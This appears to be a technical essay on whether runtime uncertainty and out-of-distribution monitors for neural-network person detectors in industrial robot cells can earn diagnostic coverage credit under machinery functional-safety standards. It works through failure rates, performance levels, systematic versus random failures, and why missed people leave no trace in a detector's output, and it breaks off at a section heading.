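# Runtime uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection as diagnostic coverage for person detectors

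## Person detectors, safety functions and diagnostic coverage

A person detector is a neural network that takes a camera image or a laser scan and marks where people are in it. Manufacturers want to use these networks to slow or stop robots and vehicles when somebody comes near, a job that fences, light barriers and laser scanners mostly do today. Every person detector misses people some of the time. A runtime monitor runs alongside the detector and raises an alarm when the detector's output looks unreliable. Machinery safety standards use diagnostic coverage (DC) to measure how well a machine's self-tests find its own faults. A high DC lets a designer claim a higher level of safety from the same hardware. Whether a monitor's alarms can count towards DC is an open question.

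### A camera over a robot cell

For example, a robot arm might stand in the middle of a production hall, under a ceiling camera. Driverless carts and workers carrying boxes pass through the area. The arm has to stop when a person comes near, but it should keep working when a cart does.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a laboratory version of this cell at a Fraunhofer research institute in Munich. Three ceiling cameras view the cell from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera by a box may still be visible to another. A light barrier cannot do the same job because it trips on both carts and people. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation* adds that fixed safeguards take up floor space, can be costly and rule out close collaboration between people and robots. A detector that tells people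 from carts also allows a graded response. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, an account of the project, describes three zones around the arm. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the outermost zone, slows when a person is in the middle one and stops when a person is in the innermost.

Products of this kind are reaching the market. In June 2026 FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls for robots, and the chip company NVIDIA launched a system that uses cameras on the building to control robots near workers, according to The Robot Report's *FORT and NVIDIA launch AI-driven Outside-In Safety blueprint* (2026). Robotics 247's *Automate 2026* lists the parts of NVIDIA's platform that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland is examining to see if they are ready for safety certification: the computer, its operating software and the sensor link. Established methods for hardware and conventional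 software apply to all of these parts, and the list does not include a learned detector.

### What a detector outputs, and what counts as a miss

For each person it finds, a detector returns a rectangular box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The designer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every box that scores lower, including one around a crouching worker that scores 0.35. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep the worker's box, but also more boxes around coat stands and carts.

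To test a detector, engineers compare its boxes with boxes people have drawn by hand around everyone in the picture. Two boxes usually count as a match if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, reaches a minimum, commonly 0.5. Suppose the hand-drawn box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 25 pixels to the right. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, which gives 0.6, so they match. At a shift of 40 pixels, the value drops to 0.43 and they no longer match.

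A miss, or false negative, is a person in the monitored area who has no matching detection. A false detection, or false positive, is a box that matches nobody. The box with the 40-pixel shift therefore produces one of each, although in a real cell the robot would probably have stopped. The opposite error is worse, because a box around a worker's torso can pass the overlap rule while leaving out the outstretched arm, the part nearest the robot. Researchers devised the rule to compare detectors, so a published miss rate has to be reinterpreted before it can describe a hazard.

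Kurzidem and colleagues counted 1,897 misses among 7,532 people (about 25%) in their own test set of 2,520 images. They had deliberately filled the set with difficult cases, so the figure does not estimate everyday performance. The detector missed some people because they were partly or wholly behind an object, often a box they were carrying. It missed others because they were in postures that are rare in training images, such as bending down to tie a shoe, or wore clothing that changed their outline, such as a fire protection suit. Neither the camera nor the computer had broken in these cases. Safety engineers call such a limit of the design or of the learned function a functional insufficiency.

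### Safety functions and the two kinds of failure

A safety function is a machine function whose loss immediately raises the risk to people. In the robot cell, the safety function is "stop the arm when a person enters the inner zone". It depends on a chain of parts: the camera, data link, computer, detector software, and the switch that cuts power to the motors. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, calls such a chain the safety-related part of the control system. A note to the definition includes any monitoring system used for diagnostics. A runtime monitor used to claim diagnostic credit therefore has to meet the standard's requirements itself.

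A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when somebody needs it. If the camera freezes on a picture of an empty floor, the arm keeps moving when someone walks in. A safe failure stops the machine, as when a power supply dies and production loses ten minutes. Detailed figures for how a component's failures divide between the two are often unavailable. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), the German accident insurers' guide to ISO 13849-1, gives the usual approximation of half dangerous and half safe.

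The safe state is the condition the machine enters when something is wrong. For a robot arm, this is normally a protective stop, though reduced speed may be enough in an outer zone.

A miss affects the worker much as a dangerous hardware failure does, and a false detection much as a safe one does, but detector errors and hardware failures have little in common in their causes. Nobody can predict when a particular part will wear out or break, but a failure rate per hour describes such failures well. A detector that misses a crouching worker in a brown coat against a brown pallet, however, will tend to do so every time the scene recurs.

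### The formula for diagnostic coverage

DC is the share of dangerous failures that the machine's own tests detect, weighted by how often each failure occurs. Engineers write the failure rate as λ. They split the dangerous failures into a detectable part (λDD) and an undetectable part (λDU), add up each part over all failure modes, and divide:

DC = ΣλDD / (ΣλDD + ΣλDU) = ΣλDD / ΣλD

Take a camera channel with four dangerous failure modes. The rates are round numbers for illustration.

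| Dangerous failure mode | Failures per billion hours | Self-test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Image freezes | 800 | Frame counter |
| Data link corrupts the image | 600 | Checksum |
| Memory fault in the computer | 400 | Memory test |
| Image slowly loses contrast | 200 | None |

The total is 2,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is about one in 57 years of continuous running. The tests detect 1,800 of the 2,000, so DC is 90%. The remaining 200 go undetected, a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

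ISO 13849-1 sorts diagnostic coverage (DC) into four bands. Coverage below 60% counts as "none", from 60% as "low", from 90% as "medium" and from 99% as "high". Hauke and colleagues explain that the simplified calculation most machine builders use takes only the lower edge of the band. Without its memory test, the example channel would have a DC of 70%, which the calculation would treat as 60%. Designers seldom work out DC from individual failure modes. An annex to the standard lists typical tests with ready-made values of 0, 60, 90 or 99%, but the real effectiveness of some tests depends so strongly on the application that it can lie anywhere between 0 and 99%.

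A test counts toward diagnostic coverage only under certain conditions, several of which apply to runtime monitors. Detecting a fault must lead to a safe state in time. The arrangement closest to a detector with a monitor is Category 2 in the standard, a machine with a single working channel and a separate test channel. Here the requirement means having a second way to cut the power, since the normal switch may be the part that has failed. A warning alone is acceptable only where the risk is low and the machine has no means of reaching a safe state.

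The test also has to run often enough. For a Category 2 machine, the rule of thumb is 100 tests for every demand on the safety function. If people enter the cell ten times an hour, that means a test every 3.6 seconds. This rule does not apply when the test runs at the moment of the demand and brings the machine to a safe state before the hazard arises. A monitor that checks every image would rely on this exception, so its speed matters a great deal. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, at which a worker covers 80 centimetres during half a second of delay.

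In the simplified method for Category 2, the dangerous failure rate of the test equipment should be no more than twice that of the channel it tests. The two should also have few causes of failure in common. Hauke and colleagues put the tolerable share of common-cause failures at about 2% of a channel's dangerous failure rate, and write that at 10% or more the benefit of a redundant structure almost vanishes. This condition is hard to meet for a monitor that uses the same camera image as the detector, because glare or a dirty lens can disable both at once.

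### Performance levels and failures per hour

DC helps determine the performance level (PL) that a machine builder has to show. The PL is a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest) for how dependably the control system carries out a safety function. Each grade corresponds to a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The related standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SIL) for the same purpose, and machinery needs only SIL 1 to 3.

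| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in (continuous running) |
|---|---|---|
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |

The camera channel from the earlier example shows how DC affects the PL. Self-tests reduce its rate of undetected dangerous failures roughly tenfold without a better camera, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the range for PL c, to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the range for PL d. A full calculation also allows for failures of the test equipment, which makes the second rate somewhat higher. The PL also depends on other factors, including the architecture and the precautions against design and software errors.

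These are rates per hour, whereas detector tests give fractions of people or images, and the two are easy to confuse. Kurzidem and colleagues set PL b as the target for their detector, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and measured a miss fraction of 0.2518. They then considered combining consecutive images, so that the system overlooks a person only if the detector misses that person in every image. Since 0.2518 to the ninth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, they conclude that nine images would meet the target.

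That result is a probability per block of nine images, while the target is a frequency per hour. Suppose the camera delivers ten images a second and one worker stays in the area for an hour. The hour contains 4,000 separate blocks of nine images. At 4 × 10⁻⁶ per block, the expected number of blocks in which the detector misses the worker in all nine images is 0.016, about 1,600 times the limit for PL b. Even if the worker were present for only one minute in the hour, the expected number would be about 27 times the limit.

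The multiplication also assumes that misses in successive images are independent. Kurzidem and colleagues state this condition and add that it amounts to assuming no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies, but their own examples violate it. A worker tying a shoe looks much the same in the ninth image as in the first, so a detector that missed the first will probably miss the rest. The chance of missing that worker nine times in a row could be close to the chance of missing that worker once.

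### The families of runtime monitor

If repeating the same detection does not remove such misses, a separate component might at least notice them. Researchers have proposed a wide range of monitors:

- Confidence monitors use the detector's own scores and raise an alarm when these are low.
- Ensembles run several detectors, or one detector several times with random variations, and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt.
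- Detectors of unfamiliar input, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, measure how far an image, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training data.
- Failure predictors are additional networks that engineers train on a detector's past errors, so that they can flag situations where it is likely to miss someone.
- Cross-checks compare the detector's output with a different source of evidence, such as motion in the scene, the visible parts of a body or the preceding images.
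- Image and sensor checks look for darkness, blur, dirt, frozen pictures and operating conditions outside those the designer planned for.

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold for a detector or monitor, with a statistical bound on how often that detector or monitor will miss.

In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) sort monitors by whether they take their data from the network's input, internal activity or output. They conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. Most of the sixteen published methods they review target unfamiliar input or deliberate attacks on the network, and many deal only with image classification, which names the content of a picture without locating people in it. Missed objects are the stated target of only one method.

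That imbalance matters because some unfamiliar images are harmless while some familiar ones lead to errors. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and recommend judging monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions. For a person detector, the corresponding measure is monitor coverage, the fraction of the detector's misses on which the monitor raises an alarm in time.

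Monitor coverage closely resembles DC, but it is calculated from counts in one collection of images rather than from failure rates of parts. If a detector misses 1,000 people in a test and the monitor raises a timely alarm for 900 of them, its coverage is 90%, the same figure that the frame counter, checksum and memory test gave for the camera channel. Specialists disagree about whether the DC formula can apply to a learned function at all, so it remains unclear whether an alarm from such a monitor can receive the same credit as a hardware self-test.

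## Whether diagnostic coverage can apply to the errors of a learned detector

A frame counter detects a broken camera, whereas a monitor on a person detector has to detect errors by a network in which nothing has broken. Safety engineers sort failures into random and systematic ones, and they calculate diagnostic coverage from the rates of random failures. Much of the disagreement about monitors is over whether a missed person is more like a random failure or a systematic one.

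### Uncertainty as a self-test

An explicit case for DC comes from the car industry. Uncertainty estimation means making a network output a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) observed that researchers often cite safety as the purpose of this work without explaining the connection. They explain it by borrowing the procedure that engineers follow for hardware faults under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

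The procedure begins with a list of fault models, the specific ways the output can be wrong. "False negative" alone is too coarse, because some errors matter more than others. Aravantinos and Schlicht would list a missed pedestrian separately from a missed bicycle, and a heading that is wrong by less than 5 degrees separately from one that is wrong by less than 10. A list for the robot cell might include a person the detector misses in the inner zone, a box that leaves out an outstretched arm, and a person the detector places half a metre too far from the robot.

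Each fault model then needs a means of detection. An uncertainty estimate is continuous, whereas a fault is either present or absent, so engineers set a threshold and treat any value above it as an alarm. They also design a reaction to the alarm, such as a protective stop. The detector still makes as many errors, but fewer of them lead to harm.

Aravantinos and Schlicht measure the method's diagnostic coverage as the share of faults in a test set that raise the uncertainty above the threshold.

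This avoids the question of whether an uncertainty figure is correct, which researchers have found very hard to answer. Suppose two networks both find the same pedestrian, and one reports an uncertainty of 0.2 while the other reports 0.4. The test data contain no true value for uncertainty, so nobody can look up which figure is right. Running either network again gives the same answer. Running several varied copies produces a spread of answers, but the spread comes from the networks and guarantees nothing about the world. A designer who only wants to catch faults does not need to know which figure is right and can check how often the alarm goes off when it should.

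Even if its premises are accepted, the proposal has two weak points. First, an uncertainty needs an output to attach to, which exists in the pedestrian example because both networks have found the person, but may not exist when the detector misses someone. Second, Aravantinos and Schlicht show how one might calculate coverage, but they report no measurements to show that it would be high.

Another difficulty is that diagnostic coverage depends on a list of fault models. The standards supply one for hardware, but Aravantinos and Schlicht did not expect a standard list for networks any time soon, because developers still use networks for very different functions, from finding objects in flat camera images to placing them in three-dimensional laser scans. Each developer therefore has to write a list, and the coverage figure applies only to the faults on it. If the list omits the outstretched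 arm, a coverage of 95% does not measure how often the monitor would notice one.

### Random and systematic failures

Random failures are typical of hardware, where nobody can predict a single breakdown but a rate per hour describes many of them well.

A systematic failure is one tied deterministically to a cause that people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) takes this definition from IEC 61508. The standard example is an ordinary software bug. A program that mishandles dates on 29 February will do so on every leap day and in every copy.

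Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that estimating a failure rate for a bug makes little sense, although this counts against their own proposal. Once somebody has found the bug, it is reproducible and there is "zero acceptable reason for not fixing it". Standards therefore prescribe work instead of a measured failure rate. At the lowest integrity level of ISO 26262, the recommended tests execute every statement in the program. At the highest level, they also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

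IEC 61508, the general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also separates random hardware failures from systematic faults. The February 2025 draft of Part 2, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), has one clause on quantifying random hardware failures and separate clauses on avoiding and controlling systematic faults. Annex C gives the calculation of DC for "a hardware element". According to the introduction, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. A manufacturer who meets all the requirements may still claim the target failure rate for the safety function, so for systematic failures the claim rests on meeting those requirements rather than on a measured frequency.

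By this definition, a trained network's misses are systematic. Given the same image twice, the network returns the same boxes. Removing a particular miss requires changing the design, usually by adding training images and retraining. The computer that runs the network can suffer random faults, and DC applies to those, but the misses that Kurzidem and colleagues counted did not come from broken hardware. On a strict reading, there are no random failure rates to put into the formula, so DC is undefined for a monitor that catches 90% of the misses.

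### Are unpredictable errors random?

Aravantinos and Schlicht reply that the two kinds of failure are less distinct than they look. If a pedestrian in an image moves very slightly, the network may detect the person in one version and miss the person in the other. The network is still strictly deterministic, because the two inputs differ. The same is true of hardware. When a chip works on Monday and fails on Tuesday under seemingly identical conditions, the conditions did differ, since some of its atoms had moved. Engineers call the failure random because they cannot know or control that difference. They also cannot foresee how a network will react to a small change in an image, so Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that its failures should be treated as random too. Conventional software is different because a programmer can read the rules and work out what they will do.

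Although the argument establishes that a deterministic mechanism can require statistical treatment, it does not show that a network's errors share the other properties that make hardware failure rates useful. Three differences between network errors and hardware failures matter for a person detector.

Adding a second camera of the same model greatly reduces the chance of having no working camera, because hardware copies fail separately. But a second copy of the same network, given the same image, misses the same worker at the same moment. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of TR 5469, therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity in development teams, labelling rules, training data, computers and sensors.

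Misses also differ in how long they last. A miss that depends on a tiny change in the image will probably vanish an image or two later, and the arm will slow down a fraction of a second late. The worker in a brown coat against a brown pallet can go undetected for several seconds. Brief misses fit the comparison with random failure best, but they are also the least likely to hurt anybody. Aravantinos and Schlicht do not separate brief misses from lasting ones.

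The last difference is timing. A camera can freeze while the cell is empty, so a self-test can find the fault before anyone walks in. A detector can miss a person only when one is present, so a monitor for misses must raise its alarm during the same encounter in which the detector fails. Checks for a dirty lens or a dark hall are exceptions, since those conditions can be present before anyone enters.

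A better defence of the statistical view is that the randomness comes from the scene. The detector is fixed, but nobody knows who will come in next, what they will be wearing or carrying, or where the light will fall. Across these varied scenes, the detector will miss people with some frequency that depends on both the detector and the site.

The standards bodies have moved partway towards this position. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 notes that many trained systems are deterministic in operation, yet engineers typically characterise their performance statistically. Testing cannot give a hard upper limit on the error rate, but it can give a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs. For functions that detect people, the report envisages tests on a large database whose size depends on the target failure rate and the desired confidence. Such tests would measure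 a failure rate for errors that IEC 61508 would class as systematic. The measured rate holds only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the inputs the system receives in operation.

The usual reason for refusing to quantify systematic failures is that nobody needs a failure rate for a bug they are about to fix. That reason is also weaker for a neural network, which has no faulty line of code to correct. Kurzidem and colleagues could add their 1,897 missed people to the training data, but the retrained detector would probably still miss some of them, and it might miss others it had previously found. Any detector that goes into service will still miss some people, and somebody has to decide whether the misses are few enough.

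DC is not necessarily the right measure for what remains. The IEC draft already covers measures that act against systematic failures during operation. Annex A lists techniques for controlling failures caused by hardware design, environmental stress and operating mistakes, and includes a table on their effectiveness. None of this uses the DC calculation in Annex C. Part 2 leaves software to Part 3 of the standard, whose list of design techniques includes fault detection, independent monitors and graceful degradation. TR 5469 interprets these techniques for AI. Fault detection becomes a check for new kinds of object or a change in the surroundings, and graceful degradation becomes a response to falling certainty in an output. A developer can cite such a technique as part of the required work without claiming a DC percentage for it. However, the interpretation covers only AI elements that comply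 with existing functional safety standards, and a deep network that detects people is unlikely to comply.

### Functional insufficiencies and the mix of scenes

The more serious objection to a DC figure concerns the frequency of misses. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise although nothing has failed, a subject the car industry calls the safety of the intended functionality. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe the standard's causal chain. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which produces a wrong output that may lead to dangerous behaviour.

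Their example is a new kind of road sign that requires drivers to stop. The training data contained no such sign, so the network does not recognise it and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the output is wrong but creates no danger. In the robot cell, a fire protection suit could be the triggering condition. The functional insufficiency would be the network's poor ability to recognise unusual outlines, and the wrong output would be a missing bounding box. Whether anybody gets hurt depends on where the person is standing and what the arm is doing.

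A hardware failure rate belongs largely to the part, although heat and vibration affect it. The rate of a functional insufficiency depends on how often its triggering conditions occur. For each condition i, let rᵢ be the number of encounters per day in which it is present, pᵢ the chance that the detector misses the person in such an encounter, and cᵢ the chance that the monitor raises an alarm in time when it does. Then:

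misses per day = Σ rᵢpᵢ

monitor coverage = Σ rᵢpᵢcᵢ / Σ rᵢpᵢ

This has the same form as the DC formula, with rᵢpᵢ in place of the failure rate λ. The detector and the monitor determine pᵢ and cᵢ. The site determines rᵢ. Take a cell with only two triggering conditions and invented figures:

| Triggering condition | Encounters per day, normal week | Encounters per day, maintenance week | Chance of a miss | Misses that the monitor catches |
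|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried box hides the body | 100 | 10 | 2% | 90% |
| Person crouches at floor level | 4 | 40 | 5% | 20% |

The detector misses 2.2 people per day in both a normal week and the maintenance week. The monitor catches 1.84 of those daily misses in the normal week, a coverage of 84%, but only 0.58 in the maintenance week, or 26%. The detector, the monitor and the threshold are the same in both weeks. In the terms of ISO 13849-1, the coverage would have dropped from "low" to "none".

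DC can stay the same when the failure rate changes, as long as the mix of conditions is stable. If twice as many people came through the cell and the mix stayed the same, the number of misses would double and the coverage would stay at 84%. Some versions of the objection are therefore too strong, because they assume that DC requires constant failure rates.

Hardware DC also depends on the mix of failures. The camera channel in the earlier example had a DC of 90%, and the only failure its tests missed was a slow loss of contrast, at 200 failures per billion hours. In a dusty hall that rate might be 1,000, and DC would fall to 64% with the same camera and the same tests. So a monitor is not disqualified from having a DC just because its coverage depends on conditions.

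Hardware designers know the mix of faults and operating conditions better than detector developers know the mix of scenes. A hardware designer has a standard list of faults to consider and can limit the temperature and humidity in which customers may use the product. Abrecht and colleagues explain why scenes are harder. Nobody can specify a road environment in every detail, since the possible combinations of objects, light and weather are practically endless. Any finite collection of images will under-represent rare conditions, some of them severe. The world also changes after the developers have collected their data, as when electric scooters appeared, and the sensors age.

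These difficulties come from public roads and are milder in a factory. The owner of a robot cell can keep the lighting constant, keep pallets out of the inner zone and require orange vests. They can also count how often people carry boxes or crouch, which no carmaker can do for every street. A coverage figure for one well-controlled cell is therefore easier to defend than one in a product catalogue, because the catalogue's maker knows little about the buyer's site. But machine builders like DC partly because they can look it up in a table and use it anywhere, which they couldn't do with a figure that holds for a single cell.

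The cause of a miss also matters for the list of fault models. Abrecht and colleagues point out that very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output and need different remedies. Aravantinos and Schlicht offer "missed pedestrian" as a more precise fault model, but it describes only the output. In the table above, it would combine a condition in which the monitor catches 90% of misses with one in which it catches 20%. Splitting each wrong output by its likely cause would make the list longer but its figures more useful. The designer could also use the separate figures to choose which monitor to add, which the single average does not allow.

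TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, suggests adding extra examples of rare events with severe consequences, so that their share of the data reflects their risk. This helps developers find dangerous weaknesses, but coverage counted directly on such a set is no longer comparable to DC, which weights each failure by how often it happens. The designer would have to measure coverage separately for each condition and then weight the results by how often each condition is expected on site.

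### Monitors without a coverage figure

Car makers can use monitors without answering the DC question. They divide the work among three documents. ISO 26262 addresses faults in hardware and software, ISO 21448 addresses functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, and ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for components that contain an AI model.

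*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, and a perception module has to determine whether the car is on one. If it mistakes a nearby road for the motorway, the driver may let go of the wheel on a road the system cannot handle. The paper proposes requiring the module to calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If confidence falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means alerting the driver and slowing down.

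The developers then test the complete system in many scenarios and estimate the remaining risk. They compare it with a target, such as Abbaspour and colleagues' example of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, perhaps by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again. These figures are illustrative. The confidence check is justified if it lowers the total risk, so nobody has to state what fraction of the module's errors it catches.

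This approach does not require anyone to decide whether a network's errors are random or systematic, but it needs a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that undesired events occur less than once per million kilometres, developers would have to drive about three million kilometres without one, assuming that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. Few makers of robot cells could test over millions of kilometres, or the equivalent in factory hours. Changing a threshold alters the system and requires new evidence, although developers can reuse recorded data for part of it. DC is attractive by comparison because it lets an engineer test the monitor separately and use the result in a calculation for the whole machine.

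Abrecht and colleagues likewise describe monitoring for unseen data as one of several possible mitigations, along with adversarial training and combining sensors. They add that mitigations usually have to be evaluated in a concrete system and cannot be transferred to another use without adaptation. This is another reason to doubt ready-made coverage values for such monitors.

TR 5469 contains a comparable middle position for industrial machinery. Clause 10.2.2, which the Bureau of Indian Standards edition reproduces in full, describes a supervisory monitor next to the AI component. When the monitor detects potentially unsafe behaviour, the system switches to a fallback, which may be a simpler non-AI controller or may just cut the power. The monitor can examine the input, the output or the network's internal activity. The monitor can itself use AI, but then the developer has to consider how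 independent it is of the component it supervises. The clause contains a warning that classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence.

Under the clause, the developer of such a monitor considers which faults it detects, how those faults appear during operation, how well different monitors perform in benchmarks, and what intervention follows an alarm. This closely resembles the procedure of Aravantinos and Schlicht, which also measures performance. But the clause does not assign a diagnostic coverage value to the result or give a rule for converting a benchmark score into one.

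The same technical report includes an example much like the robot cell, a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates distances, conventional software builds a three-dimensional view from them, and the platform makes a protective stop if something is too close. This stop is the platform's only safety function that relies on machine learning. The analysis covers how the developers will assess the network and how its performance relates to the existing standards for safety sensors. The suggested evidence is performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, along with test plans and independent reviews. Under the report's classification, this is a Class II use of AI, which means developers cannot show compliance with existing standards directly and have to argue from a set of desired properties.

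### The rules in late 2026

TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements. When ISO/IEC published it in January 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. Several revisions have since made progress, but most documents relevant to monitors are still drafts.

The follow-up to TR 5469 is a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, it is needed because the existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes the technology hard for industry to adopt. Part 1 will contain requirements, and the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* specifies that developers should use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. It is therefore meant to supplement IEC 61508 and related standards, which contain the DC calculation.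 Part 2 will give guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 will contain examples. The project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that it was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 has been available since December 2024. In February 2026, ISO registered proposals for a version in at least two parts, the first for definitions and concepts and the second for general requirements (ISO, 2026). The proposals are at the earliest stage.

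IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, is closer to a new edition. Voting on the third edition of Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still lists the document as in development. The final draft of Part 3, on software, reached IEC for formal approval in June 2026. *Standards Development*, a web page from the British industry group The 61508 Association, gives an expected publication date of early 2027.

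Two additions to Part 2 concern monitors. Clause 7.4.12 introduces requirements for diagnostic functions, and a new Annex E introduces requirements on common-cause failures, to which any monitor that shares a camera with its detector is vulnerable. In the February 2025 draft, clause 7.4.12 is about a page long and appears among the rules for system design. The same draft keeps the DC calculation for hardware elements and the statement that systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, so the new clause does not by itself extend DC to a network's misses. Until the third edition appears, a machine builder who wants to claim DC for a monitor has to argue for it under the 2010 standard.

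## Why a missed person leaves no warning in the detector's output

A monitor can only react to something it can observe, such as the frame counter stopping when a camera freezes. But when a detector misses a person, its output often looks exactly as it would if nobody were there. This happens because of how a detector turns an image into a list of boxes.

### From candidate boxes to detections

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces this process in two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Both begin with a dense grid of candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, RetinaNet keeps all 163,206 candidates. Faster R-CNN first rates each candidate for "objectness", the likelihood that it contains any object, and passes on only the 1,000 highest-rated.

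One part of the network then shifts and resizes each candidate box to fit its contents more tightly. Another part scores the candidate for every class the detector knows, plus background. The software discards candidates that score below the threshold for every real class. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same person, so a final step called non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. Within each class, it deletes any box whose intersection over union with a higher-scoring box exceeds a limit, typically 0.5.

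The detector can lose a person at any of these steps. Miller and colleagues counted how often each step caused a miss on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the 36,335 objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The percentages below are shares of those misses across all 80 kinds of object, not only people.

| How the detector loses the object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | What a monitor could still read |
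|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fits it | 20.0% | 5.9% | No fitting box at any stage |
| The adjustment moves a fitting box off it | 2.5% | 0.1% | The box before adjustment |
| Every fitting box scores as background | 58.2% | 77.9% | Boxes with scores below the threshold |
| A fitting box gets the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% | A box with another label |
| Suppression deletes the fitting box | 7.1% | 6.6% | The deleted box and its score |

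A wrong label matters in the Munich robot cell because the arm keeps running when a cart comes near. If the detector labels a worker as a cart, the effect is the same as if it had drawn no box, and the wrong label may come with a high confidence score.

Suppression can remove the box of one of two people who stand close together. If their boxes are each 100 pixels wide and offset by 25 pixels, the overlap is 0.6 and suppression removes the lower-scoring box. Usually the arm still stops for the other person. But a camera that looks down at an angle can line up a worker in the outer zone with one right beside the arm. If suppression then removes the box of the worker beside the arm, the arm may respond only to the worker in the outer zone.

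Most of these failures leave some trace inside the detector, but a trace is useful only if it is rare when nothing is wrong. Suppression deletes duplicate boxes around almost every person the detector finds, so a deleted box is weak evidence of a miss. Miller and colleagues suggest using objectness instead. Whenever Faster R-CNN classified an object as background, its first stage had proposed that object, so high objectness without a detection might point to a miss. They did not test such a monitor, and this finding only weakly supports one, because an object counts as proposed if it is anywhere among the top 1,000 candidates. In a factory hall, hundreds of those candidates would lie on shelves, pallets and floor markings.

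### An empty list has no score

Each confidence score applies to one box, so if the detector returns no boxes, there is no score to check. An empty hall and a hall with one undetected worker both produce an empty list, and a monitor that triggers when a score falls below 0.6 raises no alarm in either case. The second case is a silent miss, which is a miss that leaves no sign in the detector's own output.

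Miller and colleagues also found that 47.2% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO, and 51.9% of RetinaNet's, left no box in the final output that could count as a misplaced or mislabelled detection of the object. Most of the other misses had a badly placed box nearby, sometimes with the wrong label. A robot would often stop for a badly placed box around a person, so misses with no such box probably make up more than half of those that matter for safety.

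Lowering the threshold recovers a missed person only if a box fits the person and its score for "person" lies between the new threshold and the old one. In 22.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 6% of RetinaNet's, no box fitted the object after adjustment, so no threshold could have helped. A lower threshold also would not help where suppression deleted the box, because the score was already high enough. For the large background group, the benefit depends on how far below the threshold the scores were, and Miller and colleagues had already set it at a fairly low 0.3. Lowering the threshold also produces more false detections. At a threshold of zero, RetinaNet would treat all 163,206 of its candidates as possible objects.

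The mix of causes also varies between sites. In images from robots exploring underground, 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's happened because the detector scored the object as background. When a person turned household objects to show a humanoid robot odd angles, wrong labels became the main cause. A ceiling camera also sees people from an unusual angle, so a monitor designed around the COCO figures might check for the wrong signs of a miss.

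A larger network does not necessarily change the pattern. When Miller and colleagues gave RetinaNet a bigger feature extractor, its miss rate on COCO fell from 32.7% to 30.8%, but the background share stayed at 78%. They left newer designs, such as transformer-based detectors, to later work. The percentages may differ for those designs, but a confidence score still describes only a box that the detector outputs.

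### Misses that last

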